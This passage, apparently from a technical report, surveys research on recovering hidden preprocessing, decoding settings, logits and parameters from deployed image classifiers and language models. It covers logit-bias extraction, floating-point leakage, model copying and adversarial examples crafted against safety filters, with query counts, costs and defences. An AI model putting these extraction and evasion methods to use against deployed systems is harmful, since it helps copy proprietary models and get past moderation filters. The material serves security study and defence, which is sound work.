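The researchers tried the method on models that developers had shared on Hugging Face, through the site's public interface. Each experiment used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classifiers, and for most models the researchers could check their answers against published settings. Identifying a resize to between 200 and 800 pixels took 632 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 543. Identifying JPEG quality took 70 queries, and identifying crop size took 52.

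The average fell to 49 queries when only common kinds of resizing were considered. The shorter list combined seven sizes with two ways of blending pixels, giving 14 possibilities, or less than four bits of secret information. Finding the sensitive pair took about 40 of the 49 queries, and identifying the resizing took only about nine.

An attacker has to do this only once and can then attack any number of pictures, using 5,000 queries for each. Secrecy therefore increased the number of queries needed to attack the first picture by between 1% and 13%, and did not increase the number needed for the rest. A hidden picture size also does badly on the two tests for a secret, because outsiders can extract it and an operator cannot easily replace it without affecting a model that takes pictures of that size.

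### Longer chains and stranger steps

Guess-and-check can identify only steps that are on the outsider's list, and a longer list takes more queries. An operator might therefore try a long chain of steps. Five steps with 20 possible settings each give 3.2 million combinations.

The outsider can, however, identify the steps one at a time instead of testing whole chains. If the first step turns two pictures into the same picture, they stay identical through every later step. The outsider can therefore treat everything after the first step as part of the model, identify that step, and then move on to the second. This reduces the 3.2 million combinations to at most 100 guesses. Sitawarin and colleagues call the extension trivial, though their query counts are for resizing, cropping and compression tested separately. They also point out that cropping and resizing can nearly always be done in either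 order if the sizes are adjusted to match, so the outsider may not need to find the right order.

Chains held up better than single steps against informed attackers. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the bare model required a change of 19.1. One nearest-neighbour resize raised this to 90.5 for an uninformed attacker but only 19.4 for an informed one. A chain of resizing, cropping and JPEG compression raised it to 283.1 for the uninformed attacker and 153.7 for the informed one. The protection that remains against the informed attacker does not depend on secrecy, although a better attack might reduce it.

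*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three defences, each a combination of components, against attackers who knew all the parts. Fooling one of them, a set of three independent detectors, took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest detector alone.

Unusual steps seem more promising than long chains of ordinary ones. Some neural compression programs are not idempotent, meaning that they alter a picture again each time they run. Even if an attacker guesses the step correctly, applying it in advance therefore changes what the model receives. Pre-images might still work in principle, but they are hard to find if every pixel affects the output. Sitawarin and colleagues tested eight such compressors and a neural denoiser against attackers who already knew the step. In all nine cases, knowing it reduced the change the attack needed by a factor of 1.6 to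 5. The secret was therefore valuable, but the study does not show how an outsider would obtain it, because its identification experiments included none of these steps.

If a preprocessing step varies at random, an outsider would have to test a guess about it by comparing how often each label appears, because the same picture can produce different labels even when the guess is right. Transforms chosen by a secret key are different because the method itself can be public.

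For text, deleting invisible characters is idempotent and easy to guess. Rewriting each request with a language model is harder to guess, and it isn't idempotent, since rewriting the result again will seldom reproduce it word for word. An operator who hides an unusual step like this probably gains more than one who hides an image size, though, as with any secret method, nobody can say how much more.

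### Rounding pixels as a defence

Researchers once hoped that rounding the input would stop adversarial examples even if attackers knew the rounding rule. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed using fewer shades of each colour and smoothing the image, on the grounds that needlessly large input spaces give attackers more opportunities. The method worked well against attacks designed without it in mind.

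He and colleagues tried attacks that took the processing into account. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they rounded each colour to eight shades and still fooled the classifier with every picture. Rounding raised the average change needed to fool it from 0.214 to 0.945, but people still could not see the change. Smoothing the pictures did not increase the change needed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that such defences had looked strong because rounding hid the gradient that attackers follow. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale became 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to calculate the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp to calculate the gradient. For steps that barely alter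 a picture, such as JPEG compression, they calculated the gradient as if the step were absent.

Athalye and colleagues reduced the thermometer-encoded classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, whereas an earlier attack with the same maximum change per pixel had left it at 50%. The encoding's designers had also combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

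In the original results, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on obscured gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

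"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" notes in a footnote that image quilting, a defence that rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones, may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know its exact process. This is a rare suggestion that secrecy could help such a defence, but its source is correspondence with the designers, not an experiment.

Rounding helps with very simple pictures. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested it against attackers who knew the rule. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, reducing each pixel to black or white raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75% and barely lowered accuracy on unattacked images. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black (0) or white (1). The attacker could change each value by up to 0.3, and a black pixel raised to 0.3 still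 rounds to black.

The same idea helped little on photographs. With eight shades per colour, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose only from 4% to 9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. Photographs contain every shade, so many pixels lie close to a rounding edge. The eight shades are about 36 levels apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The attacker in this test could move a pixel by two levels, enough to push about one pixel in nine over an edge if pixel values are evenly spread. Each of those pixels then jumps by 36 levels, so rounding magnifies the changes it fails to remove. More shades make the jumps smaller but put more pixels near an edge.

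### Identifying the processing of deployed systems

In 2022, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* described an attack that exploits a service's resizing and its classifier together. The attack needed only output labels to work on a commercial image-analysis service. The paper also found most existing defences against resizing attacks ineffective.

More recent studies concern chatbots that accept pictures. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its own tests, reports that a set of test pictures was usually enough to identify the method used to shrink images and the software behind it.

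In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) inferred such settings from written answers. Models of this kind cut a picture into small square patches before interpreting it. The researchers asked them to count the cells in coloured grids. When the cell edges line up with the patch edges, no patch has a cell edge inside it, and the model often miscounts. For Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, accuracy dropped at cell sizes that were multiples of 14 pixels, which suggested 14-pixel patches.

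GPT-4o showed no regular pattern until the researchers placed the grids on a larger blank canvas. This suggested that it resized every picture to one fixed size. They compared four candidate sizes using a test much like the one based on idempotence. If an outsider resizes a picture to the right size beforehand, the service's own resizing changes nothing, so the answers should match those for the untouched picture more often than with a wrong size. Excluding ties, 512 pixels beat each of the other three sizes by about three to one, and none of those three clearly beat another.

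The full procedure used about 48,000 queries per configuration. Hu and colleagues say that a sixth of that number is enough to show the pattern, at a cost of roughly $10 to $50. Even this smaller number is far more than the 49 to 632 queries in the earlier study, though still cheap. The method can fail if the service resizes images at random, processes them at several scales, or crops them based on their content. Hu and colleagues recommend random processing as one defence.

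Knowing the settings brought only a modest gain when the researchers prepared adversarial images on other models and tried them on the commercial ones. The success rate rose from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. The attacks that used the settings were also designed to leave the other company's model unaffected, so knowing the settings may not account for the whole gain.

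Some operators publish much of this information anyway. Anthropic documents how Claude resizes and pads pictures, because users who ask where something is in a picture otherwise get misaligned coordinates. In its example, a scanned page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels shrinks to 924 by 1,307, and padding then extends each side to a multiple of 28 pixels, twice the patch size that Hu and colleagues inferred. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* applies each model's resizing rules to estimate a price, and Cohere publishes its size limits and the size of the tiles it divides large pictures into.

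Someone who has the resizing settings can work out some of a system's blind spots without sending a query. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of pictures that have different correct answers to the same question but become identical numbers after resizing. Their method produced such pairs for 17 of 20 configurations, and they proved that it could not for the other three. A model that receives only the resized picture must treat both pictures in a pair alike, so on average it is right exactly half the time on these pairs, however long it reasons. In all 18 pairs they scored, the model's scores for the two pictures were identical.

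Keeping the settings secret does not remove these blind spots. A moderation service's classifier may never receive a detail that anyone can see in the full-size photograph. The check by Cakiroglu and colleagues needs only the resizing settings, so an operator can run it before deployment and choose a configuration that does not allow such pairs, or give the classifier a larger copy of each image.

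## Hidden sampling settings and withheld probabilities in language models

For each word it writes, a language model scores every possible next word, and the user sees only the one the software picks. Operators often keep the selection rules secret, and many also withhold the scores. Outsiders have recovered the rules by counting outputs, and the scores by using a setting that the operators offered.

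### From logits to a token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. At each step the model gives every token a raw score called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The software usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, but it can instead choose the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Operators can adjust the random draw by first dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

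Most tokens in the vocabulary are unsuitable at any given point in a text, but a random draw will sometimes pick one. Operators therefore often exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

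Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. With k = 3, the software keeps the first three, whose probabilities add up to 0.90, and divides each probability by 0.90 to get 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. Setting p = 0.80 gives the same result, because the first two probabilities add up to only 0.75. If there were 100 equally likely tokens, k = 3 would still keep three of them, while p = 0.80 would keep 80.

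Both rules amount to a probability threshold that the operator applies before releasing any output. Tokens below the threshold never appear, however often a user repeats the prompt, so users can infer the rule from their absence.

### Counting the answers that never appear

If a prompt makes all 26 letters equally likely but only ten ever appear, the software has probably excluded the other 16. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT to report the roll of a twenty-sided die, and it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Chance is unlikely to explain the six missing numbers, because the researchers took 115 samples for their die prompt, and any one face of a fair die has only a 0.3% chance of not appearing in 115 rolls.

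To estimate k, they asked for random nouns and random adverbs, and counted the different first words that came back. The count can't exceed k, and reaches it after enough samples. They stopped when both prompts gave the same count and the rarest word for each had appeared at least twice. The two counts also show whether the model uses top-k or top-p sampling, because top-k keeps the same number of words for every prompt, while top-p keeps many for a prompt with hundreds of plausible answers and few for a prompt about months.

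The researchers tested this on four open models, with 100 random values of k between 1 and 500 for each. They report average errors of 0.9 to 2.3, depending on the model. These averages look too low, because only 71% to 81% of the estimates were within five of the true value. If a fifth of a model's estimates are off by six or more, the average size of its errors must be at least 1.2, but the model with that share of misses has a reported average of 0.9. The averages must either leave out the worst misses or let overestimates and underestimates cancel. The method was most accurate for k below 300, which covers most applications.

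Estimating p also requires knowing how likely each answer was before the cut-off. Language models produce some numbers more often than others, so the faces of ChatGPT's die can't be assumed equally likely. If they were, each face would have a probability of 0.05, and 14 faces would put p between 0.65 and 0.70. Ippolito and colleagues instead sampled answers from five versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and used the version whose answers were closest to ChatGPT's. Adding up the probabilities of the most likely answers gave p = 0.79 for the die. Prompts about months, dates and a hundred-sided die gave 0.84, 0.74 and 0.86, for an average of 0.81.

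Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that figure. The four estimates span 0.12, although the researchers were aiming for an accuracy of 0.05, and OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT during the tests. A low temperature would also have made the rarer numbers less frequent, and the method did not separate that effect from the effect of p. The missing die rolls are good evidence that something was suppressing unlikely answers, but they only weakly support a p of 0.81.

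### Recovering the temperature and the cut-off from frequencies

Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, used how often each token appears as well as which tokens appear. Their method needs the model's original probabilities for the two likeliest tokens, before any temperature or cut-off. Call these p₁ and p₂, and call the frequencies in the service's output q₁ and q₂. The temperature τ is then

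τ = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂)

The formula works because p₁/p₂ equals exp(z₁ − z₂), while q₁/q₂ equals exp((z₁ − z₂)/τ). A cut-off rescales both frequencies by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the five-token example, the original ratio is 0.50/0.25 = 2. If the two tokens are sampled about 73% and 18% of the time, the new ratio is about 4, and the temperature is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5.

Once the temperature is known, dividing a token's original probability by its output frequency gives the total probability of the tokens that the cut-off kept. The example's first token appears 56% of the time, so the total is 0.50/0.56, or about 0.90. The operator had set p to 0.80, but including the third token raised the total from below 0.80 to 0.90. Naseh and colleagues accept this overestimate because the estimated value produces the same outputs for that prompt. The overestimate was tiny in most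 of their tests. With GPT-3, all six estimates of temperature or p were within 0.005 of the true value.

Ippolito and colleagues got a good estimate of temperature with about 10,000 queries. To estimate k, the number of permitted tokens, they used 1,000 queries for k = 40 and 8,000 for k = 100, though fewer might have been enough. If all the permitted tokens were equally likely, seeing every one would take only about 171 queries on average for k = 40 and 519 for k = 100. This is why they worked hard to find prompts with evenly spread answers.

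In the worst case, an attacker has to work out temperature, top-k and top-p settings that are used together. Naseh and colleagues estimate that this would take 400,000 queries of five tokens each, which would have cost $0.80, $1, $4 or $40 on the four versions of GPT-3 then on sale. They compare this with the $63,000 a hypothetical company would spend paying people to judge the output of nine possible settings. They tested the attack only on systems they had set up themselves.

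They also tested a countermeasure in which the service replaces a tenth of the generated tokens with random ones, preferably chosen from the likelier candidates. This shifted the estimates by about 0.1, so that, for example, a temperature of 0.8 looked like 0.92 and a p of 0.8 looked like 0.90. The text became slightly less predictable, with perplexity, a standard measure of unpredictability, rising by between 0.2% and 9%.

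The countermeasure was tested only against an attacker who didn't know about it. All six estimates rose by 0.09 to 0.17, so someone who knew the replacement rate could correct for much of the shift. The test shows that random replacement makes the original formula less accurate, but not that it would protect the settings if the operator published the countermeasure.

### What the outsider must know first

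To find k, an attacker only needs to count the distinct tokens the model produces for a prompt with many plausible answers. To find p or the temperature, the attacker needs a good estimate of the model's original probabilities. Naseh and colleagues list three ways to get one: the service may report the probabilities of the top tokens, it may run a public model that the attacker can also run, or the attacker may extract the probabilities by some other method. The second case was common in 2023, when many start-ups sold products that added instructions to another company's model.

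Keeping the model secret therefore protects the top-p setting better than hiding the setting itself. Ippolito and colleagues found that their estimates of p were worse when the reference model differed from the target, and they say their top-p method is less applicable to new proprietary models. An operator who runs a well-known model hides very little by keeping p secret.

### Measuring logits with only the top token

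Most services do not release all their logits or probabilities, but some let users add a chosen number, called a logit bias, to the logits of selected tokens. OpenAI and Google offered this in 2023. The feature has ordinary uses, such as discouraging a word or restricting an answer to "yes" or "no", but it also lets a user measure how far any token's logit is below the highest one.

Suppose a prompt ends with "the sky is", and the model gives "blue" a logit of 14.2 and "grey" a logit of 11.6. With greedy decoding, the service returns "blue". If the user adds 2.5 to the logit for "grey", it rises to 14.1 and the service still returns "blue". If they add 2.7 instead, it rises to 14.3 and the service returns "grey". The user then knows that the original logits differ by between 2.5 and 2.7. Repeated halving, the same search that finds a hidden threshold, can shrink an initial range of 0–100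 to a width of less than 0.001 in 17 queries.

A user who sees only a safety filter's decisions cannot learn the scale of its scores, but a user who can set a logit bias on a language model can learn the scale of its logits, because the bias is in the same units. The smallest bias that makes a token the most likely equals the gap between its logit and the top token's logit. Softmax converts the gaps for all tokens into the full set of probabilities that the operator withheld. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) described this method, which requires one search for each token in the vocabulary.

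Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) made it much cheaper in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They compared several kinds of access, including access to services that also return the logarithms of the top few tokens' probabilities (log-probabilities). In the table, "bits of precision" is the average number of correct binary digits in each recovered logit.

| What the service returns | How the attacker uses the bias | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
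|---|---|---|---|
| Top five tokens and their log-probabilities | Raises four tokens into the top five at once | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top token and its log-probability | Can only lower a token's logit by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Top token only | Searches for one token's gap at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Top token only | Adjusts many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 |

With log-probabilities, each query compares four tokens with the most likely unbiased token, so one query yields four logits. Without them, the best method biases many tokens in the same query, and the attacker learns only that the returned token's biased logit is at least as high as all the others. OpenAI allowed biases on 300 tokens at a time, so the identity of the returned token could reveal up to log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, compared with one bit when there are only two possible tokens. Carlini and colleagues calculated the fewest queries that any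 method could need if the logits were evenly spread. For 18 bits of precision, their formula gives about 3.0 queries per logit, not far below the 3.7 they achieved.

Withholding the log-probabilities therefore reduced the attacker's precision by five bits and required about 15 times as many queries. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the attacker needed 370,000 queries per prompt instead of 25,000, but could still recover the logits. Restricting the bias reduced precision more. An attacker who could only lower a token's logit by 1 got 6.1 bits of precision, even though the service still reported a log-probability. Repeated queries might have improved on this.

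### What the logits disclose

An attacker who can see a language model's logits can work out its hidden size, which is the length of the list of numbers the model computes just before the logits. The final layer multiplies this list by a large table of weights to produce one logit per token. If the hidden size is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. The attacker can collect the logits for more and more prompts until each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent sets at that point is the hidden size.

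Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They recovered the exact hidden size of all five, which OpenAI confirmed. For two small models, ada and babbage, they also recovered the final layer, up to an unknown mixing of its columns, for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version. Storing a model's weights with fewer digits, another kind of quantisation, did not hinder the attack. Recovering an open model's hidden size took the same number of queries whether its weights were stored in 16, eight or four bits.

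The researchers saw no immediate practical harm in the extraction of one layer, and their method can't extract the next. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had found the same weakness independently and published an estimate of 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their measurements pointed to a size between 4,600 and 4,650, but they attributed the excess to faulty outputs and chose 4,096 because designers usually use powers of two.

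Finlayson and colleagues regard the leak as useful to customers. The set of all the logits that a model can produce acts as a signature. When they took an output from one saved version of a small open model, it matched the signature of that version, but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. A customer who has measured a service's signature can therefore check whether the operator has changed the model without telling anyone:

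- If the logits and the signature stay the same, the operator has not updated the model.
- If the logits change but the signature does not, the operator has changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model.
- If the signature changes, the operator has retrained the model more fully or replaced it.

A partial change in the signature might also reveal a popular lightweight method of retraining, though Finlayson and colleagues left the detection algorithm to later work. The signature could expose a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence, unless the company had retrained the model slightly to avoid detection. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm, since knowing the hidden size does not let a competitor copy the model or improve its own. The argument is convincing for the hidden size but less so for the complete probabilities,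 which help people imitate a model or reconstruct hidden prompts. Finlayson and colleagues reply that both threats already existed.

### A limit that reveals the secret behind it

Carlini and colleagues considered several defences, including a limit on how many biased queries a user may send for each prompt. The attack needs at least as many logits per prompt as the hidden size. If a query reveals at most five logits, an operator could stop the attack by allowing fewer queries per prompt than a fifth of the hidden size.

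Carlini and colleagues warn against the obvious way to set the query limit, which is to calculate it from the model's true size. Suppose the hidden size is 4,096 and the operator allows about a fifth as many queries, 819. An outsider can send the same prompt until the service refuses, count 819 accepted queries, and multiply by five to get 4,095. They would then guess 4,096 without recovering any logits. Using the same limit for every model, such as 200 queries, would not reveal a model's size.

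The same problem can arise with any visible setting that an operator calculates from a secret one, because outsiders may be able to reverse the calculation. Even a well-chosen limit requires the operator to record everyone's queries and to pool those records across accounts to catch an attacker who uses several. Pooling also creates privacy risks.

### Rounding that reveals more than it hides

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. In exact arithmetic, a user who can set logit biases can therefore learn the differences between logits but not their absolute values. Computers round, however, and Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that this rounding reveals the absolute values.

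The spacing between standard 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two, so it is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above. In Chen and Gong's example, one model gives two tokens logits of 30 and 28, and another gives them 29.875 and 27.875. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The user adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the second's, which should put the second token slightly ahead in both models. In the first model, the second total is rounded to 32 because the spacing there is too coarse to represent the lead. The tokens tie, and the first wins if the software's tie-breaking rule favours it. In the second model, both totals are just below 32, where the spacing is fine enough to keep the second token ahead, so it wins.

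By varying the biases that a user can add to the logits, Chen and Gong recover a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries, seeing only the winning token. The guarantee assumes greedy decoding, stable logits and a known range for them. A version that searches for the range itself succeeded on all 128 test inputs with each of three widely used programs for serving models. To prevent the attack, they propose subtracting the highest logit from all of them before adding the user's bias, rather than after, so that any amount common to all the logits is removed first. In their tests, this removed every difference that the attack had relied on.

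In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format inside commercial models from the rounding in 20 log-probabilities, all obtained with a single query. In BF16, a common but coarse 16-bit format, logits between 16 and 32 are all multiples of 0.125. Log-probabilities are logits minus a shared constant, so an outsider can try different constants until every value lands on one format's grid. This is similar to inferring a rounding step from differences between scores. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

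### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its service after the customary 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. A customer soon reported in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, that a logit bias still affected which tokens the model wrote but no longer affected the returned log-probabilities.

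OpenAI had left the bias control in place but hidden its effect on the log-probabilities. This ruled out the most efficient attacks, which read that effect. But a bias still changed which token the model returned, and the 3.7-query method needs only that. The blog post says the restrictions made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Finlayson and colleagues add that once someone has measured a model's signature, an attacker can reconstruct a new output from only as many logits as the hidden size, or about 4,000 instead of 100,000, and anyone can reuse a published signature.

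Services that had never offered a logit bias, such as Anthropic's, were not vulnerable. Finlayson and colleagues also judged that removing the bias would work, since nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it, but that withholding log-probabilities would not. An attacker can measure the gap between two tokens' logits by finding the bias that closes it, which is possible without log-probabilities but not without the bias.

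Removing the bias gives only limited protection. Users can still estimate a likely token's probability by repeating a prompt and counting, as Naseh and colleagues did. This does not work for most of the vocabulary, because a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million draws, and a top-k or top-p cut-off stops it appearing at all, even if the operator publishes the setting. Carlini and colleagues warn that other controls, such as a freely adjustable temperature or top-k setting, might leak logits through a series of queries.

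Removing the logit bias also takes a useful feature away from customers. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of tokens that the model may not use, which would keep some of its uses and still block their attack. With greedy decoding, a user could learn the order of the tokens by banning the top one each time, but not the gaps between their logits.

### The interfaces in 2026

As of December 2026, OpenAI still lets users set a logit bias from −100 to 100 on supported models in its Chat Completions interface, according to its help page on the feature. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's technical reference for that interface, covers models up to the GPT-6 series and warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

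Customers have reported that support for these settings differs between models. In a forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that by default GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting and GPT-5.5 did not, while more of the reasoning models accepted temperature and top-p with reasoning switched off. APIYI, which resells access to models, found that GPT-6 Astra rejected the temperature setting. OpenAI's reference treats such gaps as differences in what each model supports, not as a security measure, but they remove controls that the attacks relied on. For instance, without a temperature of zero, a user may have to repeat each biased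 query to find out which token is most probable.

Removing users' control over temperature and top-p also leaves the operator to choose them, so users must again infer them from outputs. Reasoning probably makes that harder. If the model reasons differently each time, the first word of its visible answer comes from a different set of probabilities each time, and counting first words across repeated queries mixes those sets together. Ippolito and colleagues and Naseh and colleagues did their work before reasoning models were on sale, so their query counts and costs are a poor guide to how long a hidden cut-off would stay secret in one.

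## Rounded scores against model copying and training-data inference

A classifier's scores can help an outsider copy the model or work out whose records its operator used to train it. Rounding the scores has stopped attacks that relied on very small differences, but attackers have overcome it by measuring larger differences, combining more answers or using only the labels. In most of these experiments, the attackers knew the rounding step or could see it in the answers, so the results show the effect of rounding itself rather than of keeping it secret.

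### Solving for a model's parameters

Model extraction means reconstructing a model's parameters or behaviour from its responses to queries. A customer might do it to avoid paying for each query. Someone trying to get past a spam or safety filter might do it to test their attempts on a copy that the operator can't monitor.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easy extraction was with the detailed scores that companies then returned. The simplest case is logistic regression. This model multiplies each of d input values by a weight, adds the results to a constant β, and turns the total into a probability:

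p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The attacker can invert the logistic function, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the weights w and intercept β, and d + 1 answers are usually enough to find all d + 1 unknowns. The researchers trained two regression models of their own on Amazon's service and copied them with 650 and 1,485 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

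Rounding makes each equation slightly wrong, and the size of the error depends on the score. With two decimals, a released score of 0.50 means p is between 0.495 and 0.505, so w·x + β is between −0.02 and 0.02. A released score of 0.99 leaves a much wider range, from 4.18 to 5.29. An attacker can reduce the effect of rounding by choosing inputs with scores near 0.5 and by collecting more equations than there are unknowns, so that the errors partly cancel.

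Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regression, the multi-class version of logistic regression. Rounding scores to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still produced far better copies than an attack that used only labels. BigML, one of the services they studied, already rounded to five decimals.

Rounding did more to protect decision trees, which sort each input through a series of questions to an endpoint, or leaf. The attackers used the score to identify the leaf. If two inputs received different scores, they had reached different leaves, and by varying the inputs the attackers could find the questions that separated them. Rounding can give several leaves the same score. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack, although two trees were as easy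 to copy as before until the researchers rounded to two decimals. Rounding did not protect regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, because the researchers rounded only the confidence scores and the predicted number still identified each leaf.

Withholding scores altogether made models take more queries to copy but did not prevent copying. For linear models with two classes, an exact attack took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as with scores. A less exact method needed only 827 to produce copies that agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs. With several classes, the average was 26,000 queries, about 100 times as many as with scores. Copying small neural networks took 108,200 queries each, and the copies matched the originals on about 99% of test inputs.

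### Training a substitute

An attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the original can train one to match its scores, without solving any equations. In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) trained substitutes for image classifiers without any real images. They sent the target pictures of random noise and trained a substitute network to give the same scores. They then chose new sets of scores at random, used the substitute to design pictures that it would give those scores, and sent the pictures to the target. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

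The table shows how accurately the originals and the copies classified real test pictures.

| Pictures | Original | Copy made from full scores | Copy made from two-decimal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 91.9% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 92.0% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 95.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% |

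Rounding scores to two decimals lowered the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point on three of the four collections. On MNIST, accuracy rose by almost five points. Rounding can't have supplied extra information, since an attacker with the full scores could have rounded them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that less certain scores sometimes help training. The improvement could also be chance variation between training runs, in which case the small losses on the other collections mean little either. Even when they rounded every score to 0 or 1, the copies of the MNIST and KMNIST classifiers were over 80% accurate.

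Yuan and colleagues estimate that the attack needed about 120 million queries for each of the three easier collections, at a cost of $30,000, and 750 million for CIFAR-10, at a cost of $187,500. They argue that this is cheaper than hiring experts and collecting data, but it is expensive for copying classifiers whose training data anyone can download. A published detector that looks for unusual distances between queries flagged none of the 300,000 pictures they checked, although so many queries ought to be conspicuous.

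Yuan and colleagues designed adversarial examples on copies made from the full scores, and 92% to 100% of those examples also fooled the original classifier. The operator of a safety filter may therefore have more to fear from an attacker with a rough copy than from a competitor with an exact one.

### How rounding defeats an exact extraction

Some attackers aim to recover a network's weights to many digits. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, students on a course at MIT, tested rounding against the best-known attack of this kind, which Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov published in 2020. They then designed a new attack to account for the rounding.

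Both attacks apply to ReLU networks, which consist of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. A network with one layer of such units has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

The output changes linearly until a unit switches on or off. When unit j switches, the slope jumps by vⱼwⱼ, that unit's weights multiplied by a single number. For example, 2 × max(0, 3x − 6) has a slope of 0 below x = 2 and 6 above it. An attacker who finds every switching point and measures the slope on both sides therefore has every unit's weights, apart from some scales and signs that the attacker can work out afterwards.

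The 2020 attack finds switching points by comparing the output halfway along a line with the average of the outputs at its two ends. If they differ, the output bends at a switching point somewhere along the line. The attack then measures slopes by moving the input by a hundred-thousandth or less, to avoid crossing another switching point. It recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries.

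Noman and colleagues rounded each output to a multiple of s = 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. At N = 32 the step is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that the 2020 attack relies on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less, so the rounded outputs are usually identical and the measured slope is zero. They ran the attack on nine small networks, made by training each of three designs from three random starting points. It succeeded on eight of them at N = 64, where the rounding is too fine to have any real effect on ordinary 64-bit numbers. It failed on all nine at N = 32, 16, 8 and 4.

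This looked like protection with no drawback. At N = 32, rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in 10¹⁰ on average. Noman and colleagues wrongly describe this as smaller than the rounding noise of 64-bit numbers, which can represent differences of about one part in 10¹⁶. A user could detect the rounding but would have little reason to mind it.

### Slopes over a wider window

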